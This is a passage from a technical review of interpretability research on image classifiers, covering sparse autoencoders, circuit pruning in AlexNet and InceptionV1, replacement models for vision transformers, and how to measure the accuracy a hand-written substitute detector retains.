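A newer design, the TopK autoencoder, has no penalty and keeps only the *k* largest feature activations. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, chose it partly because ordinary autoencoders often end up with many features that never activate. He applied it to layers mixed4a to mixed4e with *k* = 32 and 16 times as many features as units. In mixed4d, colour features relied largely on units from a branch with 1×1 kernels, which narrows the search for the weights behind them.

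The decoder also shows how to substitute a recoded detector for a feature spread over many units. If the recoded version gives the value *g* where the autoencoder gives *fᵢ*, the layer's new activations are

x + (g − fᵢ)dᵢ

This changes one feature and keeps everything else, including the part of *x* that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Replacing *x* with its reconstruction *x̂* would be a much harsher test because it discards that part.

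### The missing curve detectors

The ten curve units in mixed3b leave gaps between some orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for detectors that fill these gaps using sparse autoencoders, which researchers had until then used mostly on language models. The study covered the five early layers whose units Olah's group had sorted into families. Gorton sampled ten positions from each training image, favoring strongly activated ones because most positions show background and produce little activity. Training used about 5 billion activations. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as units. In mixed3b, Gorton used only the 96 units with 5×5 kernels, where the curve detectors are concentrated, with eight features per unit, or 768 in total.

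Gorton then tested the features with the same kind of drawn curves that the original researchers had used to test the units. Some features closely matched known curve units, while others responded to orientations for which no single unit existed. The network had therefore represented these orientations only as combinations of units.

The autoencoder also split some units that had been hard to label. Unit 44 in the second layer, which Olah's group couldn't classify, separated into features for brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. A unit in mixed3b that detects boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one for fur.

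The most informative case is unit 3b:359, which responds to curves at two very different orientations. It split mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature's maximum activation fell, while the maximum activations of the two single-curve features rose. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also means the features found depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

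Gorton presents these results as examples, not a systematic test, and did not measure the classifier's accuracy with reconstructed activations. Later experiments on all of mixed3b showed that many features are spread across units with different kernel sizes. Curve features are among the most concentrated, with up to about 80% of their positive weight on the 5×5 units. An autoencoder trained on only those units can still miss part of a feature, and a recoded version based on it would miss the same part.

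### One block for every orientation

Gorton filled the gaps with more detectors, each for a narrow range of orientations. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that this division into ranges comes from the autoencoder and that the network has one continuous representation of a curve's orientation. Nick Cammarata, who sorted the photographs for 3b:379 by hand, is a co-author.

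An autoencoder might split a continuous quantity into several features because doing so reduces its reconstruction error. Suppose a network stored a curve's orientation θ as the two numbers (cos θ, sin θ), which trace a circle as the curve turns. An autoencoder has fixed directions and can only add them in positive amounts. If it has eight features 45 degrees apart and uses one at a time, a curve halfway between two of them is 22.5 degrees from either. The reconstruction then misses sin²(22.5°), or about 15%, of the squared length. With sixteen features, the worst case is about 4%. More features always reduce the error, so the number of "curve detectors" would depend on the size of the autoencoder, even though the network uses only two numbers.

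Fel and colleagues therefore group directions into blocks and make the choice of blocks sparse. They developed three versions. In the one they used for curves, each block *g* has a matrix *D_g* whose rows are directions at right angles to each other. Its coordinates are

z_g = γ x D_gᵀ

where γ is a scaling factor shared by all the blocks. The method keeps the *k* blocks with the longest coordinate lists, sets the others to zero, and rebuilds the activations as the sum of z_g D_g over the blocks it kept. Training minimises the reconstruction error. The length of z_g shows how strongly the concept is present, and its direction shows which variant is present, such as a curve at 30 degrees. The coordinates can be negative, since a ReLU on each would cut off most of a circle.

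The researchers first tested the method on artificial data made by adding up points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. Blocks recovered 93–97% of the variance of each shape, close to the best possible 99%, while a TopK autoencoder recovered about 53%. The data fit the method's assumption exactly, so the test shows that blocks work when the assumption holds, but not whether it holds for real networks.

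In InceptionV1, a single block with 16 dimensions stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation. Fel and colleagues split its response into Fourier modes, which are waves that repeat a whole number of times as the curve makes a full turn. The mode that repeats once accounts for 59% of the variance and distinguishes all 360 degrees. The mode that repeats twice accounts for 18% and has the same value for a curve and the same curve turned upside down. The mode that repeats three times accounts for 12%.

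Any response to orientation can be written as a sum of such waves, so the researchers checked whether the smaller modes were noise. They kept the once-per-turn part of the block's input, replaced the rest with random noise of equal strength, and ran the same analysis. With the random noise, each of the other modes accounted for about 0.04% of the variance, compared with the measured 18% and 12%.

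This rules out noise, but separate detectors would produce a similar pattern. A bell-shaped response to orientation with a standard deviation of 25 degrees has about 54%, 30% and 12% of its variance in the first three modes. The curve units were already known to have bell-shaped responses, so the modes don't show whether the network has one continuous representation or a ring of overlapping detectors. Fel and colleagues write that the units "read off" the block, but they can't mean this causally, because the block's coordinates are weighted sums of unit activations. Better evidence for their view is that training grouped the curve directions into one block without any information about curves.

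The result still changes what a person would try to recode. Instead of writing ten or more separate detectors, they could write one function that gives a curve's strength and orientation, and derive a detector for any angle φ from it. The square roots of the three variance shares are roughly in the ratio 1 : 0.55 : 0.45, which suggests a formula such as

ReLU(cos(θ − φ) + 0.55 cos 2(θ − φ) + 0.45 cos 3(θ − φ))

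This gives 2 for a curve at angle φ, about 1.1 for one 30 degrees away, 0.4 at 45 degrees, and 0 beyond about 54 degrees. It is only an illustration, since it leaves out curvature and the thin streaks that the original tests found. But changing one number in it produces a family of detectors.

A substitute would still have to supply each unit's activation, because the next layer takes its input from the units. The block doesn't reproduce those activations exactly. In the network's raw response to curves, the once-per-turn mode accounts for 44% of the variance, compared with 59% in the block, and the next two modes account for 26% and 17%. The block therefore smooths out some of the sharper differences between orientations. Even a perfect rewrite of the block would lose these differences unless the remainder were kept.

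Fel and colleagues describe their work on InceptionV1 as statistical, and they didn't test how replacing a block would affect the labels the model assigns. They did test how coarsely they could round the activations of DINOv3, a large image model trained without labels, before classification suffered. They passed the rounded activations to a fixed linear classifier, and its accuracy hardly changed until the activations kept only about 80% of their variance. Depth estimation needed about 90% of the variance to retain 95% of its accuracy. But rounding affects all features a little, whereas a recoding that loses the same amount of variance could remove one feature completely.

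### Replacing the activity of a vision transformer

If features are easier to understand than units, researchers could try using them to describe a whole classifier. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) attempts this for vision transformers, a type of network that cuts an image into square patches and keeps a list of numbers for each. Every layer adds an update to these lists, and the running total is called the residual stream. A step called attention passes information between patches, but with hundreds of patches there are too many exchanges for a person to follow.

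The researchers trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of each layer in three models: ViT, a transformer trained on image labels; DINOv2, trained without labels; and CLIP, trained on images and captions. They accepted an autoencoder if its squared error was below 15% of the squared size of the activations. They then labelled 6,600 features by hand. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 non-experts found that, in every layer, the features were easier to interpret than single units.

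The replacement model is a graph with features as its nodes. An extra node in each layer can represent the error, meaning everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. To find out which earlier features matter, the method estimates the importance of a link from feature *u* to a later feature *d* as

(effect of d on the class score) × (effect of u on d) × (u − its median value)

If raising *d* by 1 adds 2 to the score, raising *u* by 1 adds 0.5 to *d*, and *u* is 3 above its median, the importance is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. The method picks the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the previous layer with the strongest links to them, and repeats this back to the start of the network. It averages each feature over all the patches, which makes the graph small enough to read but loses information about position.

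Replacing the class score with the activation of one feature gives the circuit for that feature. One such circuit in the ViT ends in a layer 3 feature that detects the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features in layer 0 feed a line detector in layer 1, lines feed a simpler curve detector in layer 2, and lines and curves together feed the final detector. InceptionV1 builds its curve units in a similar way, and DINOv2 and CLIP also combine lines at different angles into curves. Explicit rules for detecting curves might therefore work in more than one kind of network, although some details would differ. For example, one corner detector in the first layer of the ViT fails when the corner falls across two patches, so an accurate rewrite would have to include the patch grid.

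These graphs explicitly show which features influence which, but they don't rewrite the computation. The effects in the formula come from the original network's gradients, which measure how a small change in one number affects another. The paper acknowledges that the method captures attention and the other processing steps only indirectly and doesn't explain what they do.

To test a circuit, the researchers set the features outside it to their median values and measured how much of the class score remained. The score is the output for the target class minus the average output over all classes. If *m* is this score, then

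faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

On 1,500 ImageNet validation images, faithfulness was higher for circuits of features than for circuits of units:

| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Selected units | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |

These figures summarise circuits of many sizes, up to one that includes every feature, so 94.1% isn't the result for a small, readable circuit. It also measures faithfulness, not accuracy. If the full model scores 10 for the correct class and the empty circuit scores 2, a circuit that scores 9.5 is about 94% faithful, but it still gives the wrong label if it scores another class 9.6. Fidelity could be low for the same reason.

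The paper doesn't report how accurately a transformer classifies images when it runs on the features alone. Reconstruction errors could also accumulate if every layer kept only its features, and the 15% limit applies to each layer separately.

The paper's only accuracy comparison tests the effect of removing a few features from the ViT. The researchers looked for features that the model wrongly relied on in seven classes, such as graffiti for freight cars, and switched off one for each class. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. The model also became better at telling real examples of these classes from images that contained only the misleading feature, with the average AUC rising from 0.854 to 0.904. Because the rest of the original network was still running, the comparison doesn't show whether explicit rules could replace it without losing accuracy.

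## Cutting out the connections a detector needs

Finding the unit or direction that represents a concept doesn't show which parts of the network compute it. Even in AlexNet, a fairly small classifier, one unit in the third layer depends on more than 12,000 connections, each a grid of weights between two units. Circuit pruning removes the connections that matter least to a chosen unit. The smaller network that remains takes in the same pixels and gives roughly the same response, so anyone rewriting the detector has fewer weights to explain.

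In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) required each connection to either keep its trained weights or be set to zero. Engineers who prune networks to reduce computation usually retrain the remaining weights after each cut. Hamblin and colleagues did not allow retraining because they were looking for a circuit that the network already contained.

### Scoring the connections

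Nobody can test every possible subset of 12,000 connections, so the method gives each connection a score that estimates how much the target unit would change without it. Let *a* be the value, at one position, of the map that a connection contributes to the later unit, and *f* the target unit's response. The score for one image is

S = (1 / HW) · Σ |a · ∂f/∂a|

where the sum runs over all positions in the map, *H* and *W* are the map's height and width, and ∂f/∂a is the gradient, or how fast *f* changes as *a* changes. Removing the connection lowers *a* to zero, so if *f* kept changing at the same rate, it would change by a · ∂f/∂a. The target unit also produces a whole map, so Hamblin and colleagues used the sum of its absolute values as *f*. They added up the scores over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two from each class.

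Suppose, for example, that at one position in one image, the target's value before its ReLU is f = 2u + 0.05v, where *u* and *v* are earlier units. Connection P adds 3 to *u* and connection Q adds −2, so u = ReLU(3 − 2) = 1. Connection R adds 10 to *v*, so the target's value is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5.

| Connection | a | ∂f/∂a | Score | Real change if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, into u | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
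| Q, into u | −2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| From u to the target | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| R, into v | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| From v to the target | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Pruning the two lowest-scored connections removes the path through *v* and lowers *f* only from 2.5 to 2. R has the largest value in the table, but the next connection shrinks it to a twentieth, so size alone would be a poor basis for pruning. Hamblin and colleagues also found that in real networks, scores based on gradients worked better than scores based on weight size.

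The score for P is three times too high, because the ReLU stops *u* from falling below zero. Each score also covers only one removal, although pruning removes thousands of connections together. So researchers have to run the pruned network and compare its responses with the original's. They can then keep cutting until the difference becomes too large.

### How few connections are enough

Hamblin and colleagues made this comparison by correlating the two sets of responses, using the same 2,000 photographs. They pruned circuits for 60 units in each of several networks, including AlexNet and InceptionV1. They also trained a second AlexNet further with a penalty that pushes whole connections towards zero. This lowered its accuracy on ImageNet from 56.55% to 53.03%, according to their appendix.

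In the second AlexNet, all 896 units in the last three convolutional layers kept a correlation above 0.99 with their original responses after losing half of their connections. The extra training had already brought between 37% and 46% of the connections in those layers close to zero, which makes this result less impressive. With around 20% of the connections or fewer, some units quickly lost their original responses, while a few kept them with only 0.1%. At that level, about 81% of the circuits no longer had any unbroken path from the pixels to the target.

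Unit 56 in AlexNet's third layer originally depended on 12,864 connections, but a circuit with 13 gives responses that correlate highly with the original ones. Following the strongest of the 13 suggests that the unit mainly detects a magenta dot to the right of the centre of its window. Its feature visualisation looks far more complicated, so someone who relied on it could easily have written a much longer rule than necessary.

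A circuit whose responses correlate highly with the original unit's may still be unable to replace it. If the circuit's responses were all exactly half as strong, the correlation would be 1, but the next layer would receive the wrong values. The correlations therefore don't measure the fraction recovered, which is the share of the accuracy lost by ablation that a substitute restores.

### Splitting a mixed unit

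Because the scores depend on the images, researchers can use the same method to look for the connections behind only some of a unit's responses. Hamblin and colleagues tried this on unit 9 in the fifth layer of the second AlexNet, which responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. If the unit detected some hidden property that both share, a circuit that preserved its response to terriers should also preserve its response to the cylinders.

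The researchers pruned one circuit for the unit using terrier patches and another using metal patches. As they removed more connections, each circuit kept its response to its own kind of patch much longer than its response to the other kind. The two circuits used the same connections in the first layer but different ones in later layers. As a control, the researchers mixed the patches, split them randomly in half and pruned a circuit for each half. These circuits overlapped heavily and worked about equally well on both halves. The unit therefore seems to combine two different computations, which could be rewritten separately.

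In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) split units in a similar way without cutting any connections. They took the 100 images that activated a unit most, calculated how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to each response, and sorted the images into two groups by those contributions. For one unit in a ResNet, the groups were lipstick and boars. But the sorting always produces as many groups as the researchers request, so a split alone isn't evidence that a unit is mixed. Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP to measure how similar the images within each group were, and left tests with people for later work.

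A unit with one clear meaning can also consist of several parts. Hamblin and colleagues drew quarter-circle arcs for an AlexNet unit that seems to detect concentric circles, and pruned a circuit for an arc at one angle. The circuit still responded to arcs of different sizes at that angle, but no longer to arcs at other angles. A circuit pruned for another angle shared few connections with it (IoU below 0.1). Right-angled corners lowered the unit's activation, also through different connections for different angles. A rewrite that only added up arcs would miss this inhibition and might respond to squares.

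### Removing a circuit to see what the network loses

These experiments tested whether a circuit can reproduce a unit's responses by itself, not whether the rest of the network uses the circuit. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* by finding a circuit, removing it and observing what the classifier could no longer do.

The method selects units rather than connections. A researcher supplies images of a concept, and the program scores each pair of units in neighbouring layers by multiplying the earlier unit's activation by its effect on the later one. It keeps a fixed number of units in each layer, choosing those with the highest total scores, then goes back and forth through the layers, replacing units until the selection stops changing. Given 100 photographs of cars and set to pick five units per layer, it found all four units in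 the InceptionV1 car circuit that Olah's group had identified by hand, along with other units that respond to cars.

For the removal test, Rajaram and colleagues needed a classifier whose decisions depended on known concepts. They made a dataset called CatFish, in which each image shows two ImageNet photographs side by side on a plain background and each class is a pair, such as "tabby and pajama". They trained InceptionV1 further on 20 of these classes, then searched for each concept's circuit. To cut a circuit, they set its units in one layer to zero, let this affect its units in the next layer, and restored the next layer's other units to their normal values.

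Cutting the tabby circuit should affect only the classes that include a tabby. Across the concepts, cutting a concept's circuit sharply lowered accuracy on classes containing that concept and slightly raised it on the others. After cutting the sports car circuit, the researchers showed the network a sports car next to a loafer. The network could still recognise the loafer but not the car, so it gave roughly equal probability to every class that included a loafer.

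Removing the units with the highest activations had a smaller effect. Removing units chosen at random had almost no effect, and the same was true of units chosen by the size of their weights, the method Olah's group had used to find the car circuit. Someone who rewrites only the connections with the largest weights could therefore miss the ones that affect the classifier's answers.

This is good evidence that the circuits affect the output, although CatFish was designed so that the concepts would matter. Rajaram and colleagues also tested the car circuit in ordinary InceptionV1. Replacing the circuit's activations with those from a banana image changed the output for sports cars more than doing the same to units chosen by other methods. However, the removal test doesn't show whether these units alone could recognise a car.

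### Circuits for whole categories

Researchers at Harvard have since put pruned circuits back into a classifier and measured its answers. Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025), in *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, pruned a circuit for each of AlexNet's 1,000 output units, one per label. They introduced a measure called circuit substitution accuracy, or CSA. Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, explain how it works. The circuit calculates the score for its own category, while the intact network supplies the other 999, and the highest score determines the label. Then

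CSA = (share of the category's images that get its label) − (share of other images that get its label)

The subtraction penalises circuits that respond to everything. A circuit that labelled every image "zebra" would get 1 − 1 = 0, while one that labelled 60% of zebras and 2% of other images "zebra" would get 0.58. Pruning can make all of a circuit's scores too high or too low, so the researchers correct them by training one number and adding it to every score. They leave the remaining weights unchanged.

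Andrade and colleagues found that a median of 5.0% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the unpruned network's CSA. CSA at first increased as they removed connections, peaking at a median of 188% of the unpruned value with a median of 13.3% of the connections left. They suggest that pruning removes some of the interference between competing pathways in the full network.

The measure may also contribute to the increase, because it gives a category's own images the same weight as those of all the other categories combined. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, raising one category's score might correctly label 15 more of its 50 images but give the wrong label to 5% of the other 49,950. CSA would go up by 0.25, even though up to about 2,500 images that the network had labelled correctly could now be wrong. A CSA of 188% therefore doesn't mean that the classifier as a whole has become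 more accurate.

Andrade and Konkle report much less dramatic figures. They selected each circuit using 20 images per category and tested it on 30 new ones. Average CSA was 47.5%, or 90.9% of the unpruned network's average accuracy of 52.3%. Average sparsity was 45.3%, and although the paper doesn't specify whether this is the share of connections kept or removed, about half remained either way. They pruned the last, fully connected layers before the convolutional ones and stopped when CSA fell below a threshold. The pruning order, the threshold and the use of averages rather than medians could all help explain the difference from 5.0%. Both sets of figures come from replacing one output at a time, so they don't show how a network would perform with all 1,000 replaced.

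These circuits detect whole categories rather than single cues. A zebra circuit runs from the pixels to the label and can include anything that training linked to zebras, such as stripes, legs or dry grass. We therefore can't infer from the 5.0% figure how many connections a curve or colour detector needs.

A category circuit can also depend heavily on which images researchers use to find it. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), Anani, Lorenz and colleagues ran a discovery method 1,000 times on random subsets of a class's images and kept only the units it selected almost every time. For digital watches, many of the discarded units responded to hands and wrists. On ImageNet, the stable circuits reached 95% accuracy with about 34% of the units, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full ResNet-101. But they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, where a circuit that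 always gave that class's label would score 100%.

*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) looks for circuits behind smaller concepts. The method starts with a unit that responds strongly to an image, sets it to zero and measures which units in the next layer become less active. It keeps a link only if the two units also share enough of their top images, meaning those that activate them most, and then repeats the process from the new units. In a ResNet, one circuit for a photograph of a peacock goes from blue tones to blue patterns. A circuit in a vision transformer begins with round shapes. These circuits are closer to single cues, although Kwon and colleagues inferred the concepts from the units' top images, which can be misleading.

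### What remains to be rewritten

Pruning reduces how many learned numbers must be rewritten as rules, but it doesn't rewrite the ones it keeps. In vision transformers, even a small circuit can leave most of the computation unexplained. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) prune connections between whole attention heads and processing blocks, and report circuits up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods. The circuits show which parts pass information to which, but each part still contains all its learned weights. Removing individual weights doesn't necessarily help either. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that this made a vision transformer's weights more modular, but not its computation.

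The magenta-dot unit in AlexNet is a much easier case because its circuit has only 13 connections, compared with about 50,000 parameters in InceptionV1's curve circuit. But each AlexNet connection is a grid of 9, 25 or 121 weights, depending on the layer, so the 13 connections contain between 117 and 1,573 learned numbers. "A magenta dot right of centre" is a person's interpretation of those numbers, and recoding the unit would still require replacing them with a rule written from that description.

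## Measuring how much accuracy a replacement keeps

A hand-written rule that replaces AlexNet's magenta-dot unit should give better accuracy than switching the unit off. Testing this replacement requires measuring the network's accuracy with the original unit, with the rule, and with the unit switched off.

### Accuracy retained and fraction recovered

Let A_original be the accuracy of the untouched network, A_removed its accuracy with the detector switched off, and A_new its accuracy with the substitute. The simplest measure is

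accuracy retained = A_new / A_original

The fraction recovered also takes the ablation into account:

fraction recovered = (A_new − A_removed) / (A_original − A_removed)

A claim that a substitute loses no accuracy means little without the network's accuracy when the detector is removed (ablated). In an invented example, a network labels 70.0% of test images correctly, 69.0% with one detector removed, and 69.8% with a hand-written substitute. The network retains 69.8/70.0 = 99.7% of its accuracy with the substitute, but it would retain 69.0/70.0 = 98.6% without one. The substitute recovers 0.8 of the 1.0 percentage points lost by removing the detector, or 80%.

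The fraction is negative if the substitute lowers accuracy more than removing the detector does, and above 1 if the classifier is more accurate with the substitute than with the original. If removing the detector doesn't change accuracy, the formula divides by zero. Researchers then can't use overall accuracy to tell a good substitute from a bad one, and need a more sensitive test.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) use a similar measure. They have a separate model predict a unit's activation on each image from a written description of the unit. They then replace the real activations with these predictions and compare the result with setting the unit to its average. Their descriptions, which are weighted sums of concepts, scored more than three times as high as those from older methods, including Network Dissection.

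They also switched off the units of a ResNet-50 one at a time and measured which images the change affected. On average, the 100 images that activated a unit most, out of 50,000, accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect. The top tenth accounted for 31% and the top half for 77%. A rule that reproduces only a detector's strongest responses could therefore miss most of the detector's effect on the network.

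### Agreement with the original network

Fidelity, the share of images on which the recoded model agrees with the original, can differ a lot from accuracy. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 images correctly and a set of rules extracted from it labels 85 correctly. If the network and the rules make their mistakes on different images, they disagree on 10 + 15 = 25 images and agree on 75. If the rules repeat all ten of the network's mistakes, with the same wrong labels, and add five of their own, the two agree on 95. The rules are equally accurate in both cases, but they describe the network much less well in the first.

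Someone who wants a readable classifier to use may care mainly about accuracy. For understanding a trained network, fidelity to the original matters more, so Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, score an altered model against the original's predictions instead of the correct labels. A fidelity score also needs an ablation score for comparison, because in the invented example, the network with the dead detector could agree with the original on up to 99% of images.

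*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the share of images whose predicted label changes after an ablation, which is one minus fidelity. It also measures the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the margin falls from 5 to 0.5, the predicted label stays the same, so the damage doesn't show up in accuracy or fidelity.

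### How large a difference could be chance

A test set is a sample, so every accuracy figure has a sampling error. For accuracy *p* on *n* images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 70% accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. That is as large as the gap between the original and the substitute in the example.

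Comparing the two networks image by image measures the accuracy gap more precisely, because images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect it. Suppose that, on 50,000 images, the substitute causes 300 new mistakes and corrects 200 old ones. The gap is 100 images, or 0.2 points, and its standard error is about √(300 + 200) / 50,000, or 0.045 points, so the loss is very unlikely to be due to chance. A substitute with 2,550 new mistakes and 2,450 corrections would have the same gap, but the standard error would be 0.14 points, so chance could explain it. That substitute would also have changed at least a tenth of the network's answers.

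In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) use McNemar's test to compare these two counts for a classifier that combines attention and Mamba layers. They stress that failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two networks are equal, since almost any loss will go undetected on a small enough test set. Before their main runs, they set a margin of 0.1 points, and they call an effect equivalent to zero only if its whole 90% interval lies inside that margin.

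A claim that a rule can replace a detector without losing accuracy needs a margin for how far accuracy may differ from the original, chosen in light of how much accuracy falls when the detector is removed. If removing the detector lowers accuracy by 1 point, a substitute within 0.1 points of the original has recovered at least 90% of that loss, but if removing it lowers accuracy by only 0.05 points, a dead unit would pass the same test. The fraction recovered is also very unstable when the loss from removal is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies the sampling error.

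### What to put in place of a removed detector

Switching off a unit can mean setting it to zero or to its average. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) chose the average in *Neuron Shapley* because it removes the unit's information about the image but keeps the mean signal to the next layer. Setting the unit to zero changes that mean, which may affect later layers.

Replacing a unit's output with its average can do more damage than replacing it with zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tried both on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and found zero significantly less harmful. One possible reason is that many units output zero most of the time after a ReLU. If a curve unit fires in only 11% of cases, replacing its output with the average adds a faint signal of a curve at every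 position, even where there is no curve and the unit would have output zero.

In transformers, researchers generally regard replacing an activation with zero as harsher than replacing it with its average. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that all the components write to the same residual stream, so a missing contribution can push later ones outside their normal range. The difference between the two methods depends on how far the average is from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy drops from both methods in seven language models. The drops correlated at 0.988 or higher in five models whose average activations were almost zero, but only at 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages often weren't close to zero.

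Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information about the image that the component would have passed to later layers. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value itself, which may resemble evidence for a different image or conflict with the rest of the network's activity. To minimise spoofing, they search for the constant that least raises the loss, the error measure that training minimises. Drawing replacement values at random can't do better on average than this constant. On a language task in a small GPT-2 model, replacing the median component with the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, and 33% as much as replacing it with its average value.

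This choice can change how good a substitute looks. Suppose the 69.0% in the invented example came from setting the detector to zero, and setting it to the best constant gives 69.6%. Measured against the best constant, the substitute at 69.8% recovers only 0.2 of the 0.4 points lost, or 50% instead of 80%. The best constant is a stricter test because a more damaging ablation makes every substitute look better. It is also fair, because a constant is the simplest possible rewrite of a detector, and a more elaborate rule should at least beat it.

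Even then, some of the damage may come from disturbing the network at a sensitive place. Kousar and Zia tested this by applying the same change as a mean ablation, but with its values shuffled among the units. In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. In DeiT-Small, a plain vision transformer, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one. They removed whole blocks, so their control can't be applied directly to a single unit, which has no other units to shuffle with. A comparable control for one unit would replace its activations with those from a different image.

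### Why retraining changes the question

All of these measures assume that the rest of the network stays fixed. If researchers retrain the later layers, those layers can adapt to the substitute, as they do behind a fixed front end, or get the same information from elsewhere in the network. Good accuracy then doesn't show that the substitute works as the original detector did.

In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed individual weights in bands sorted by size and retrained what was left. After they removed the largest 10%, accuracy stayed 10–20% below its starting level. Dividing that group further showed that the lasting loss came from a narrow band around the largest 0.1%, and the networks recovered almost fully from losing the other bands. The study removed single weights rather than whole units,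 but if a network can relearn what a replaced part did, retraining would restore accuracy whatever the replacement computed.

A network retrained with a substitute should therefore be compared with one that had the detector removed and got the same retraining. If that training raises accuracy without the detector from 69.0% to 69.9%, then reaching 69.9% with the substitute is no evidence that the substitute helps.

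### What removing a unit costs

Researchers have disagreed about whether the units that people can interpret matter more than the rest. Morcos and colleagues, at DeepMind, scored each unit by its class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The researchers set units to zero one at a time and measured the loss over all classes. In a network for handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with the increase in loss (0.095). In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to increase the loss less. This correlation came mostly from the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on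 ImageNet, selective units were no more important than others.

Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, summed this up for a general audience by saying that "cat neurons" are easier to interpret than confusing neurons, but no more important. That claim is broader than the experiment, which measured selectivity for classes. A curve detector is easy to interpret but probably has low class selectivity, because curves appear in photographs of almost everything. The technical paper acknowledges that it didn't measure selectivity for features.

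The same year, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured accuracy on each class separately. They took an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place and removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. When every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so these two drops lower it by only (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.1 points.

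This reconciles the two findings. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy but caused larger drops in the class each unit affected most. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, since some class will do badly by chance. However, removing random mixtures of units produced smaller worst-case drops, and the affected classes made sense. For instance, removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

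In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) extended this to groups of units in a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of place. For each class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on that class in the training images. They then set the outputs of the top-ranked units to zero, without retraining, and tested the network on new images. Their score for each class gives equal weight to recognising images of that class and rejecting images of other classes, so a network that never answers "ski resort" scores 50% on that class.

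| Units removed | Ski resort score | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Misclassifying every ski resort image could lower overall accuracy by at most 1/365, or 0.27 points, so more than half of the 0.7-point drop came from other classes that use the same units. Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its score to 53.0% on average. An online summary, *What One Neuron Knows*, wrongly reports this as a fall of 53 percent. The 53.0% is the score after removal, and a fall of 53 points would bring even a perfect score down to 47%, which is below chance.

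Other units matter for nearly everything the network classifies. Ghorbani and Zou ranked the 17,216 units of Inception-v3, a successor to InceptionV1, by their average contribution to accuracy as they removed units in many random orders. Setting the top ten units to their average values cut ImageNet accuracy from 74% to 38%, and doing the same to the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random units did not change accuracy. Random units are thus a useful control but a poor guide to how much a particular detector contributes. Kwon and colleagues found a similar contrast in vision transformers, where removing the concept circuits they identified lowered accuracy by 33.85 points and removing as many random nodes lowered it by 0.81.

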